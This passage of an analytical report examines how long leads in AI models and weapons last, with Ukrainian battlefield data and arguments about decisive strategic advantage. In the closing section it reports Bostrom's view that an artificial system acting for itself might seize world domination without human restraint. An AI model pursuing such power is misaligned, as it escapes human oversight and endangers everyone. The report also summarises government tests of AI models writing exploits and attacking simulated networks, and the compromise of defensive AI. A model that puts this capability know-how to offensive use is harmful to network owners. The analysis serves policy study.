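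Spending can also make up for a lag. In the Lyptus study, a closed model went from managing 3.1-hour tasks to managing 10.5-hour tasks when the researchers let it process five times as much text. At the recent doubling time, that gain equals about ten months of progress. An open model might gain less from a larger budget, but a follower with money to spend may be closer to the leader than a comparison at equal budgets suggests.

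### What happened in markets

Stock markets offer a long record of competitors copying one another, and traders who learn of a profitable rule reduce the profit by using it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 company characteristics that published studies had linked to higher or lower share returns. They compared the returns from trading on each one in three periods: the years the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication. Compared with the first period, returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third.

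The early fall of 26% happened when few traders could have known about the rule. Some of the original findings were probably flukes, since researchers who search old data long enough will find meaningless patterns. McLean and Pontiff say flukes explain at most the 26% fall, because some traders may have heard of the results before publication. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. Returns fell less where the shares were risky or hard to trade, which suggests that rivals copied less there.

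An AI system tested on old cases can lose performance for the same two reasons. An evaluator can tell these reasons apart by testing the system on new cases that date from before outsiders knew about the system, then testing it again after competitors have had time to respond.

Lopez-Lira and Tang applied language models to trading in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, released in 2023 and later extended. They used a model to classify each news headline as good or bad for a company's shares, then simulated buying after good news and selling after bad. They used only headlines that appeared after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included what the shares did next. The table gives the strategy's Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by how much returns vary.

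| Period | Annualised Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang interpret the decline as a sign that traders were adopting language models and that prices were reflecting news faster as a result. Adoption can explain only part of the decline, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and the ratio for 2022 was already 44% lower than the one for late 2021. The 2021 figure covers only three months, so it may have been high by chance. The falls in 2023 and 2024 fit the explanation better, although there was no comparable market without language models to check them against. Nobody could have earned the returns for 2021 and most of 2022 with this model, because it was not yet on sale.

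In software, a shared gain can disappear in a different way. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Some of the extra code may have been waiting for people to review and test it. The new releases may also have been competing for the same users. If 100 programs share 100,000 downloads and developers add 30 more programs, the average falls from 1,000 to about 770, even if every developer has become more productive. If only one developer had the tool, that developer might have taken downloads from the others. However, downloads can lag behind releases, and a better program can serve existing users well without attracting new ones.

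### Whether a lead can last

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that modern weapons have become much harder to copy. Before the First World War, Germany needed only about three years to build battleships like Britain's *Dreadnought*, because a country with good shipyards and steelworks already had most of what it needed. A stealth fighter combines thousands of parts that affect one another, and engineers and firms learn much of how to make them work together through experience, which stolen plans do not supply. China's J-20 entered service about twelve years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli argue that China had still not matched the American aircraft, despite extensive espionage.

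An AI model is easier to copy than a fighter aircraft in one respect, because anyone who obtains the file can run it. Training the next model is harder. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that two countries, the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced models, and that the cost of building these models grows two to three and a half times a year. If the cost triples each year, a competitor that can just afford to match the leader now will need nine times as much money to do so in two years. This concentration protects the two countries from everyone else more than from each other.

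American limits on chip exports are supposed to hold China back as well. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited reports that Z.ai had delayed releases because it could no longer rent enough advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. American developers had also made it harder for others to train models on their models' output, a practice called distillation. The article estimates that the two obstacles could stretch the lag to nine months. Nobody has measured this effect yet, and Raschka's December figures fit the estimate poorly. Amazon, which can easily buy American chips, was further behind with Ergo than Moonshot was with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two models are too few to show that chips do not matter, but something other than access to chips was clearly holding Amazon back.

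Private data can protect a lead even when everyone has the same model. A delivery firm that has recorded ten years of traffic and failed deliveries can adapt a model to its routes, and a rival cannot download those records. The protection is weaker if the rival can collect enough data of its own in a few months.

The most consequential argument is that AI will speed up its owner's research. Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead on Epoch's index and both sides improve by 15 points a year, so the follower is four months behind. If AI then raises the leader's rate to 20 points a year while the follower's stays at 15, the gap will grow to 10 points, or six months, after one year and 15 points, or nine months, after two. But the follower might also improve faster, because it can use its own slightly older models for research and may learn the leader's methods.

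Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and research scientist, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that AI capabilities spread quickly. He notes that AI researchers publish many of their main ideas, and that DeepSeek used methods developed in the West to build a model close to the best American ones despite tight limits on computing power. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside programmers produced improved versions within weeks. He says AI differs from nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have built although the physics has been in textbooks for decades, because governments can restrict enriched uranium much more easily than computer chips.

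Dotterrer thinks computing power, skilled engineers and the speed at which an organisation puts new models to use will still separate rivals. His evidence that leads disappear is stronger for models than for the military systems built around them. He relies on a three-month lag for open models, but much of the engineering he describes, such as making a model run on a ship without a connection to a data centre, resembles the work that Gilli and Gilli think is hard to copy.

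Both sides expect the gap in points to grow if progress speeds up, so a growing gap does not show which side is right. Analysts should track the lag in months, measured by the same method over several generations of models. If methods and tools spread quickly, the follower will speed up too, and the lag will stay at about four months even as the gap in points widens. If the leader's research advantage compounds, the lag will lengthen, as in the example above.

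Sudden jumps by the leader provide another test. Epoch AI's index of hacking ability put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in spring 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much of that lead remained in July. On 41 exploit-writing tasks, the best closed models achieved the most serious result 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. If an open model matches the closed models' 20 within the usual three to seven months, that will favour diffusion. If open models are still near zero after a year or two, that will favour Gilli and Gilli, at least for this skill. Epoch's list of findings includes one sign of progress, an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. That task is easier in at least one way, since a fix reveals where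 the fault is.

### Measuring a lag for a particular decision

The evaluator should start with the capability that matters for the decision and say how reliably a system must have it. Kimi K3, an open model, completed AISI's simulated company network The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after the first closed model had completed it. The best closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. Open models were therefore about three months behind in completing it at all, and had not yet caught up in completing it most of the time. A criminal who can try many companies may need only occasional success, while a firm that wants an AI system to test its security every week needs one that usually succeeds.

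A small change in the capability level can also change the measured lag a lot, because models improve in jumps. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 reached 150 points in August 2025. An open model, GLM-5.1, scored 149.9 in early April 2026, and another, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 two weeks later, so the lag at 150 points was about eight months. But a closed model had passed 151.6 points by November 2025, so the lag at that level could have been as short as five months. Reporting the lag at several levels keeps the result from depending on a single release date.

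The dates must be chosen with the same care. A leader may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and those months count if the claim is about what the leader can do rather than what it sells. The follower's date depends on who the follower is. A company that rents the leader's model on the day of its release has no lag as long as the service continues. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how some users lost such access in June 2026, when the American government required licences for foreign access to one developer's two most advanced models and the developer withdrew them worldwide. Users who had to switch to an open-weight model then lagged by as much as that model did.

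Models with equal scores can differ in cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, at their developers' advertised prices. For a buyer with thousands of such tasks, DeepSeek was ahead of the older closed model, but its low price made no difference on tasks it could not solve. Epoch also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within about a year, so a competitor without a data centre may lag longer than one that can rent servers.

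A test score is also different from useful work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could handle many of the coding jobs that customers were paying Anthropic for. Organisations also need time to adopt a model. If the leader's customers take six months to adopt a new model, and a rival obtains an equivalent four months after the leader but adopts it in one month, the rival will be using it a month before they are. These delays, as well as the models, affect whether a lead of months could decide a rivalry between states.

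The last check is to repeat the calculation with other benchmarks, including at least one that developers have not seen, and report the range. For GLM-5.2, the independent estimates of the lag run from 3.4 to almost 7 months. A firm that would recover its investment in two months can go ahead under any of these estimates, but one that needs five months should measure the lag again on tasks like its own, because the range doesn't show whether it would have enough time.

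## Measuring how long an advantage lasts in use

An owner can stay ahead of every competitor and still lose the benefit of a system, because opponents learn to defeat it. Tests before deployment give only an estimate of how soon that will happen. After deployment, the owner can measure this if someone has kept good records from the first day.

### What to record

The owner needs to keep to one definition of success. A Kyiv Post article on American weapons in Ukraine points out that published accounts leave out how close a weapon had to land to count as a hit. It quotes US Air Force figures for the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary aircraft bomb into a guided one. Half of the bombs should land within 5 metres of the target with satellite guidance, and within 30 metres without it. If the errors follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the share landing within *r* metres is 1 − 2^(−(*r*/*c*)²),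 where *c* is the distance within which half land.

| What counts as a hit | With satellite guidance | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 metres | 50% | 2% |
| Within 30 metres | Almost 100% | 50% |

Losing the satellite signal ruins the weapon under the stricter definition and halves the number of hits under the looser one. Either definition can be right for a particular target, but an owner who switches between them partway through will learn nothing about the opponent.

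Each result needs a date, a place and the number of attempts, including attempts whose outcome nobody saw. The owner should also keep a dated list of what each side changed, such as equipment, software, tactics and choice of targets. Without that list, nobody can tell what caused a fall in the success rate.

The owner should also decide in advance when to test again. Any known change by either side or unexplained drop in performance is a good reason. Suppose a weapon normally hits 60% of the time and units report 50 shots a week. Chance alone will produce fewer than 23 hits only about once a year, so the owner should retest after any week with fewer than 23. With this rule, the owner would detect a sudden collapse within a week. But if the hit rate slipped by one percentage point a week, the owner would have about an even chance of missing the decline for two months, so they should also test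 at fixed intervals.

### Excalibur shells in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell guided by GPS. The most dramatic account of its decline is *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (Patt, 2024), testimony to a US House committee. Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said that the shells hit their targets 70% of the time at first, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. He credited the example to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, and gave no supporting data.

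Two months later, The Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments in which the rate fell from more than 50% in early 2023 to below 10% several months later. According to Kyiv Post, the New York Times described a similar report on nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August.

The accounts roughly agree on where the hit rate ended, but not on where it began or how long the fall took. Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War* reports that Ukraine received the shells in March 2022 and that they suddenly began to miss in March 2023. If those dates are correct, six weeks from first use cannot be right, though Patt may be counting from the arrival of effective jamming. The agreement on the final hit rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three accounts may rely on the same Ukrainian records.

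The half-life of an advantage is the time in which a measured advantage falls to half its starting size. If the hit rate halves every *h* weeks, then after *T* weeks

end = start × 2^(−*T*/*h*), so *h* = *T* × ln 2 / ln(start/end).

With Patt's figures, *h* = 6 × 0.693 / ln(70/6), or about 1.7 weeks. With the New York Times figures, a fall from 55% to 6% over seven months, *h* is about 9.5 weeks. An army that retested the shell every month would be testing too rarely under the first estimate but more than often enough under the second.

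These half-lives describe the shell's hit rate, but an army's advantage is the difference between that rate and the hit rate of whatever it would have fired instead. If ordinary shells would hit such targets 4% of the time, the advantage in Patt's account fell from 66 percentage points to 2, a half-life of only 1.2 weeks.

### A slope or a step

The formula assumes a smooth decline, but a countermeasure may cause a sudden one. A jammer affects every shell that flies through its signal as soon as someone switches it on, so the hit rate on one stretch of front might stay at 60% for months and then drop to 5% in a day. If ten such stretches receive jammers one after another, their average hit rate falls gradually from 60% to 5%. When half of them have jammers, the average is about 33%, although the rate on each stretch is either 60% or 5%.

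If the decline is gradual everywhere, the army should fire its stock of shells quickly. If it is a series of local drops, the army should find out where the jammers are, and either send the shells elsewhere or destroy the jammers first. The Washington Post reports that Ukrainian forces sometimes attacked known jammers with drones before firing guided rockets.

The published figures give only Excalibur's rates at the start and the end, so they cannot show whether the decline was steady or sudden. A rate of about 21% in April 2023 would suggest a steady decline from January, while a rate close to 6% would suggest a sudden drop in March. The Kyiv Independent's account uses the word "suddenly", which favours a sudden drop, at least for some units.

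### Shells that nobody fires

According to the Ukrainian assessment, gunners fired far fewer shells later in the period, and many of them went unobserved. If observers had seen only 50 shells land in August and 3 had hit, the observed hit rate would be 6%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

Gunners had largely given up on Excalibur before the United States stopped supplying it, partly because each shot needed time-consuming calculations. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said of another weapon that troops in a desperate fight will try something three times and then throw it aside. Such decisions distort a weapon's recorded hit rate. Suppose two brigades fire 100 shells each. One hits 50% of the time, and the other, which faces jammers, hits 5% of the time. Their combined hit rate is 27.5%. If the second brigade stops using the shells, the rate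 rises to 50%, although the weapon has not improved. The owner should therefore report the number of shots, and who stopped firing, next to the hit rate.

Jamming was probably the main cause of the fall, but other things changed too. Kyiv Post suggests that gunners may have skipped some of the calculations or worked from inaccurate target positions. The Washington Post notes that guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that did not use GPS, and nobody has explained why. GPS jamming should not have affected the shells that did not use GPS.

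Several of the people who supplied the figures were making arguments that a steep fall would support. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that they hoped to draw attention to the problem, and Patt was urging Congress to let the military update its software faster. These motives don't make the figures false, but an evaluator should look for a source that would have preferred a smaller fall.

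Excalibur is an extreme case. Ukraine began using JDAMs in February 2023, and their success rate dropped within weeks. The makers supplied more jam-resistant guidance in May, but Russian forces stepped up their jamming and the rate reached a low in July. Even so, it was above 60% for much of the year. A single half-life can't describe a success rate that fell, recovered and fell again. Another bomb, the GBU-39, arrived in November 2023 and was still hitting nearly 90% of the time in the assessments, which end in April 2024.

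### Cost per success

As with the AI-guided drones, the cost of each success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. In the New York Times figures, a successful Excalibur strike cost $300,000 in January 2023 and $1.9 million in August. These figures do not quite fit the hit rates, because they imply a price of $165,000 a shell at the 55% rate but $114,000 at the 6% rate. The cost estimates may use a different definition of success or different months, but either way each success became roughly six times as expensive.

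A weapon can lose its cost advantage long before it stops working. Suppose a gun crew could destroy the same target with 150 ordinary shells at $3,000 each, or $450,000 in all. At $165,000 a shell, Excalibur is cheaper only while it hits more than 37% of the time. An army that waited to switch until the hit rate fell below 10% would have overpaid for months. But the calculation omits the value of speed and surprise, and firing 150 shells gives the enemy plenty of time to find the crew.

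### The contest over jet-powered drones

Since 2022 Russia has launched thousands of Shaheds, cheap propeller-driven attack drones that fly at less than 200 kilometres an hour. Ukraine responded with small interceptor drones. Defence24's *Race for the skies* reports that by June 2026, once a person had chosen the target and authorised the attack, software handled about 95% of the interception, from calculating the path to steering the final approach. Outlook India, relaying a Reuters report, says Ukraine's defences as a whole were stopping around 90% of propeller drones. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* puts the peak interception rate for these drones at about 95%.

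Russia then made its drones faster. A short list of the changes on each side shows how much happened at once.

| Period in 2026 | Russian changes | Ukrainian changes |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Record numbers of propeller drones | Many more flights by interceptor drones |
| June and July | A shift to jet drones flying at 240–500 km/h | A test of faster interceptors, several of which crashed or became hard to control |
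| August and September | Antennas that resist jamming, and sensors that make a drone accelerate when something approaches | Fighter aircraft, trials of cheaper missiles and some head-on attacks by interceptors |
| October and November | More than 1,000 jet drones in one week | More experienced crews, but restrictions on American satellite services |

Ukrainian officials have published several figures for the share of jet drones stopped. Yuriy Ihnat, the air force's spokesman, gave the July and August rates in UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones*. The September figure comes from Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026), and the three-month figure comes from Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026) reports President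 Zelensky's estimate, and UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives the full count for one week.

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones stopped | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| July | About 40% | Air force spokesman |
| August | About 60% | Air force spokesman |
| Late September | 55% | News headline |
| Three months to late October | Nearly 60% | General Staff, for the Geran-4 model only |
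| Late November | About 70% | President Zelensky, in an interview |
| 22–28 November | 77% | General Staff, 871 of 1,126 drones |

The figures are only roughly comparable. The three-month rate leaves out the Geran-5, which flies higher and faster. According to UNN's *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russian jet-powered drones* (2026), the air force's nightly reports combine drones that crews shot down with those they diverted by jamming. The General Staff's 91% figure for slower drones in the last week of November also includes cheap decoys. Every figure comes from the defending side, which wants to reassure its citizens and persuade its allies to send more missiles.

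With those reservations, about 10% of propeller drones got through. For jet drones the share was 60% in July, 40% in August, 45% in late September and 23% by the end of November. On the August and September figures, switching to jets multiplied the share getting through by four to five. Ukraine's defences improved quickly at first, then stalled, then improved again. The jets' lead over propeller drones was 50 points in July, and a half-life fitted to July and November alone would be about ten weeks. That would put the lead at about 24 points in late September, but the reported figures put it at about 35.

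The number of drones getting through matters more to the people on the ground than the share does. Russia kept increasing its launches, so a better defence did not mean that fewer got through.

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched per day | Share stopped | Jet drones not stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 48 | 40% | 29 |
| August | 92 | 60% | 37 |
| 22–28 November | 161 | 77% | 36 |

The July count comes from the Ukrainian outlet Texty, as reported in *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*. It may be low, because Texty counted about 350 jet drones in June where Reuters found about 450. The August and November rows are firmer. Between those months, Ukraine regained much of what it had lost in the share of drones shot down, but almost the same number got through each day. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) counted 255 jet drones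 and roughly 70 others not shot down that week. Jets made up about 60% of the launches but nearly 80% of the drones that got through.

Officials and units tend to mention their best results. Ihnat spoke of 85% on some days, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reports about 80% for some units. Bad nights are just as easy to find. UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with 77 drones, most of them jet-powered* (2026) gives a preliminary count for 2 December of 34 jet drones stopped out of 52, or 65%. With only 52 drones, chance alone could move that rate by 13 points either way, so that night doesn't show that the defence had become worse since November.

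The interceptor drones did far worse than the totals suggest. Defence24 estimates that in the summer they brought down only about 10% of the jet drones launched. Fighter aircraft, missiles and guns made most of the other interceptions, and pilots who ran short of missiles had to use their cannons, at the risk of flying into debris. This raises the cost of the defence. An interceptor drone costs roughly $1,000 to $2,300. Suppose a $2,000 interceptor succeeds once in four attempts and a $400,000 missile four times in five. Each success then costs $8,000 with interceptors and $500,000 with missiles, so stopping 871 drones would cost about $7 million or $436 million. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that the jets mainly threaten these cheap interceptors, which keep the whole defence affordable. Evaluators should therefore track the interceptors'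 own success rate and cost, since the national rate can rise while the interceptors become nearly useless.

### Deepfake detectors

A civilian system can do worse in use even if nobody tries to defeat it. Deepfake detectors are programs that judge whether a picture, recording or video is genuine. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available detectors on material that had circulated online in 2024. Their scores were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on the new material did better, but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

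This comparison doesn't give a half-life, because the older test sets may have been easier from the start. In that case, the detectors never had the ability their scores implied. To measure a decline, researchers would have to freeze a detector and run it every few months on a fresh sample collected the same way each time.

They would also want to know why it was declining. Some people alter their fakes to escape detection, but the material also changes for ordinary reasons, such as new image generators and changes in how social networks compress files. One check is whether false alarms on genuine recordings have increased. People don't make genuine recordings to fool a detector, so an increase would mean that ordinary change is at least part of the cause.

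Openly labelled fakes can help separate ordinary change from deliberate evasion, because their makers have no reason to avoid detection. Suppose a detector caught 95% of the fakes in an old test set. On new material made with the same few programs, it catches 70% of the labelled fakes and 60% of the deceptive ones. Ordinary change would then account for about 25 points of the fall, and deliberate evasion for up to 10. Evasion may account for less than that, since deceptive fakes may differ in other ways, such as being shorter or of poorer quality.

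The two causes need different remedies. Regular retraining on recent material should recover most of a loss from ordinary change. But evaders will adapt to the retrained detector too, so its owner also needs to run adaptive tests after each update.

### Whether speed of adaptation is the advantage

Clark, Crone and Patt argue in *The Quick and the Dead* (2026), a Hudson Institute report, that if opponents soon counter most new weapons, an army should perhaps worry less about its weapons and more about how fast it can change them. They say a force that adapts faster can decisively defeat one with better equipment. Their historical model is Prussia's use of railways. Every major power in nineteenth-century Europe had railways, but only Prussia built the organisation to concentrate its armies with them. They expect software, sensors and AI to be available to everyone too, and the advantage to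 go to the army that can collect data from each engagement, alter its systems and send out the new version before the enemy reacts.

Their best example is the Black Sea, where Ukrainian teams redesigned their naval drones after each engagement and kept a much larger Russian fleet out of open water. Patt testified that Ukrainian units with their own programmers had drones that were about 50% effective, while units that relied on companies for changes struggled to reach 20%. However, the more effective units may also have had better pilots, or may have attracted programmers because they were already successful.

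Suppose a weapon hits 60% of the time for eight weeks, until the enemy finds a countermeasure, and then 10% of the time for another eight weeks, until its owner finds a fix. Over many such cycles, its hit rate averages 35%.

| Change | Average hit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Owner finds fixes in four weeks instead of eight | 43% |
| Both sides take four weeks instead of eight | 35% |
| Owner's weapon hits 80% before each countermeasure, at the old speed | 45% |

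Speed helps only if the other side does not speed up equally. In this example, a better weapon also helps slightly more than a faster fix. If the countermeasure arrived in two weeks, the faster fix would help more, because the owner would have little time to use the better weapon. Hudson's claim is therefore strongest where countermeasures come quickly. Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine is at its best for only about two weeks, far less than the two and a half years the Allies needed to counter night attacks by U-boats. But his two-week estimate rests on the same unpublished evidence as his Excalibur figures, and the GBU-39 fits it poorly.

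A side that adapts quickly but gains little would count against the argument. RUSI found in 2026 that Russia had greatly improved its precision strikes without gaining a greater foothold in the war, according to Forces News. Clark can reply that Ukraine was adapting too. He told JED (2026), a journal of electronic warfare, that the Ukrainians had adapted faster than the Russians and that both sides were now in "an adaptation competition". That explains a stalemate, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because any outcome can be explained by saying that the more successful side adapted faster.

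Another would be a contest decided by quantity. Ihnat said in October that Ukrainian crews were getting better at stopping jet drones but that their supply of weapons was not growing. Russia changed its drones and also built about 3,000 jet drones a month, and Ukraine's faster learning was only just enough to keep up with the numbers.

To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to measure speed separately from success. They could record how many days each side takes to get a working fix to half of the units that use a weapon after it begins to fail. They would then forecast which side will do better over the next six months, first using only the numbers of weapons and crews, then adding the repair times. If the repair times do not improve the forecast, speed of adaptation is probably a smaller advantage than Hudson claims.

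## Testing claims about power between states with models and wargames

Some writers claim that the first state to build a sufficiently advanced AI system could gain power over all the others, whereas a better shell or a faster drone changes one part of a war. No trial can test this claim directly, so analysts break the argument into steps, build mathematical models of the contests involved and run wargames, in which people play the parties to a conflict.

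### The argument in its holders' terms

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as superiority in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. This requires much more than an ordinary decisive advantage, which only has to settle one contest.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He reasoned that if AI systems took over AI research, those months could separate a system roughly as able as a person from one far beyond any person. He expected the resulting military advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, partly because robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

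*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their critical infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent that retaliation, which it might do by making the oceans transparent so that it could find every missile submarine. A claim that is right about the first level may be wrong about the second, so an evaluator should ask which one its author means.

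Mitre (2025), of RAND, was more cautious in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. He said artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, might produce a "wonder weapon" and with it a significant first-mover advantage, but he presented this as a possibility to plan for rather than a prediction.

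### Four steps that all have to hold

The argument holds only if a state leads in AI, converts that lead into weapons or cyber power, and uses these before rivals respond, and if retaliation fails.

The first step fails if rivals catch up, as developers of open-weight models have usually done within months. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) predicts that AI-driven discoveries will spread rapidly to America's rivals, leaving a short window of advantage. Aschenbrenner argues that a short window may be enough if AI is improving itself. The Foreign Affairs article also assumes that most discoveries will come from private firms and academics using commercial models, but a government that kept its best model secret might hold its lead for longer.

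The second step takes time because laboratories and factories work more slowly than software. In an OpenAI paper in *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century's worth of progress, and submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might be easy to find. However, the submarines' owner could use the same ten years, and perhaps the same AI, to make them quieter or to build decoys. Faster research also wouldn't necessarily increase the number of sensors on the seabed tenfold.

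A cyberweapon avoids most of this delay because it needs no factory. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. Sulmeyer expects AI to change this, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts. The results on AISI's ranges support his view about skill, but no security team was defending those networks.

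To complete the third step, an armed force has to absorb the technology before its rivals respond. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on this absorption, and compared a force that fails at it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that AI depends on plentiful data, which businesses have but armies often lack in the confusion of war. Rivals can also attack the system itself. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* describes cyber, physical and electromagnetic attacks on a military AI's data, algorithms and computing power. Secrecy is the best reply, because rivals cannot respond to a weapon they learn about on the day of the attack.

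The last step is the most demanding. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) counts a military advantage as decisive only if the leader can prevent a nuclear power from credibly threatening retaliation. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missile launchers, and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.9% against each.

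The calculation assumes that launchers fail one at a time. A cyberattack on the system that sends the launch order could disable all of them together, so someone who believes in strategic monopoly can reasonably put more weight on a cyberattack than on better sensors. But the threatened country can respond to that too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that states losing ground might automate their launch decisions, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Automation would make retaliation more likely to succeed, but it would also raise the risk of accidental war.

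If someone gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have held, the whole argument has a 24% chance of holding. At 90% each, the chance is 66%. Aschenbrenner would defend high numbers for all four steps by arguing that a system able to improve itself could also design weapons and plan their use. Because the same reason supports every step, a sceptic can't treat them as independent.

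Even a state that completed all four might not use its position, as the United States did not during its atomic monopoly. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that many restraints on human governments, such as reluctance to stake everything on an even bet, would not apply to an artificial system acting for itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that nobody has specified what the advantage would consist of. It asks whether destroying rivals' nuclear and AI arsenals would be sufficient, and whether a state could get the same result without violence, through extremely effective persuasion. Until supporters of the claim answer such questions, there is no way to measure whether a state has the advantage.

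### RAND's four competitions

A RAND team led by Zachary Burdette took a different approach, dividing warfare into four smaller contests and asking how AI would affect each one if both sides had it. The team used historical cases, simple equations and results from computer science, and called its conclusions a preliminary assessment. The MIT Security Studies Program announced the study in January 2026 in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*.

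| Competition | Conclusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and quality | Quantity could gain a significant edge | AI makes uncrewed aircraft cheaper and more capable |
| Hiding and finding | The contest stays open | AI can also organise decoys and false signals |
| Central and dispersed command | A mixture remains best | Headquarters and forward units each know things the other doesn't |
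| Cyber offence and defence | Defence benefits in the long term | AI can help programmers write code with fewer faults |

Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* reports that the team wants the United States to spend more on cheap mass and deception, and to assume that its opponents will be sophisticated and adaptive. The team also warns against relying on an unassailable first-mover advantage.

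People who accept the third conclusion can still disagree about how large a headquarters should be. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that staffs should be much smaller and supported by AI, because China plans to disrupt American decision networks and a large central staff is an easy target. This proposal fits a mixed system of command, but an army that relied on AI for staff work would have to keep the AI running under the same attacks.

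ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* notes that a defender's AI can itself be attacked. An intruder who takes over a program that watches the whole network gains access to everything the program can see.

The study's main weakness as a test of decisive advantage is that it assumes both sides have AI. It can show that AI doesn't automatically favour attackers, but not what happens when one side is years ahead. The study also didn't have opposing teams play out the four contests together, although success in one might decide the outcome of another. For example, an army that wins the cyber contest may be able to read the enemy's plans for deception.

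### Rework the example with Lanchester's square law

To compare quantity with quality, the RAND team imagined 300 fighter jets fighting 950 cheaper drones, with each jet nine times as lethal as a drone. The drones win, according to a model that British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War.

Let *J* be the number of jets and *D* the number of drones. Each jet shoots down drones at a rate *a*, and each drone shoots down jets at a rate *b*. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, then

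d*D*/d*t* = −*aJ* and d*J*/d*t* = −*bD*.

So *aJ*² − *bD*² stays the same throughout the fight. The jets win if it is positive, and the drones win if it is negative. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a side's strength is its lethality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The U.S. Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains that doubling a force's size quadruples its power, while doubling its lethality only doubles its power.

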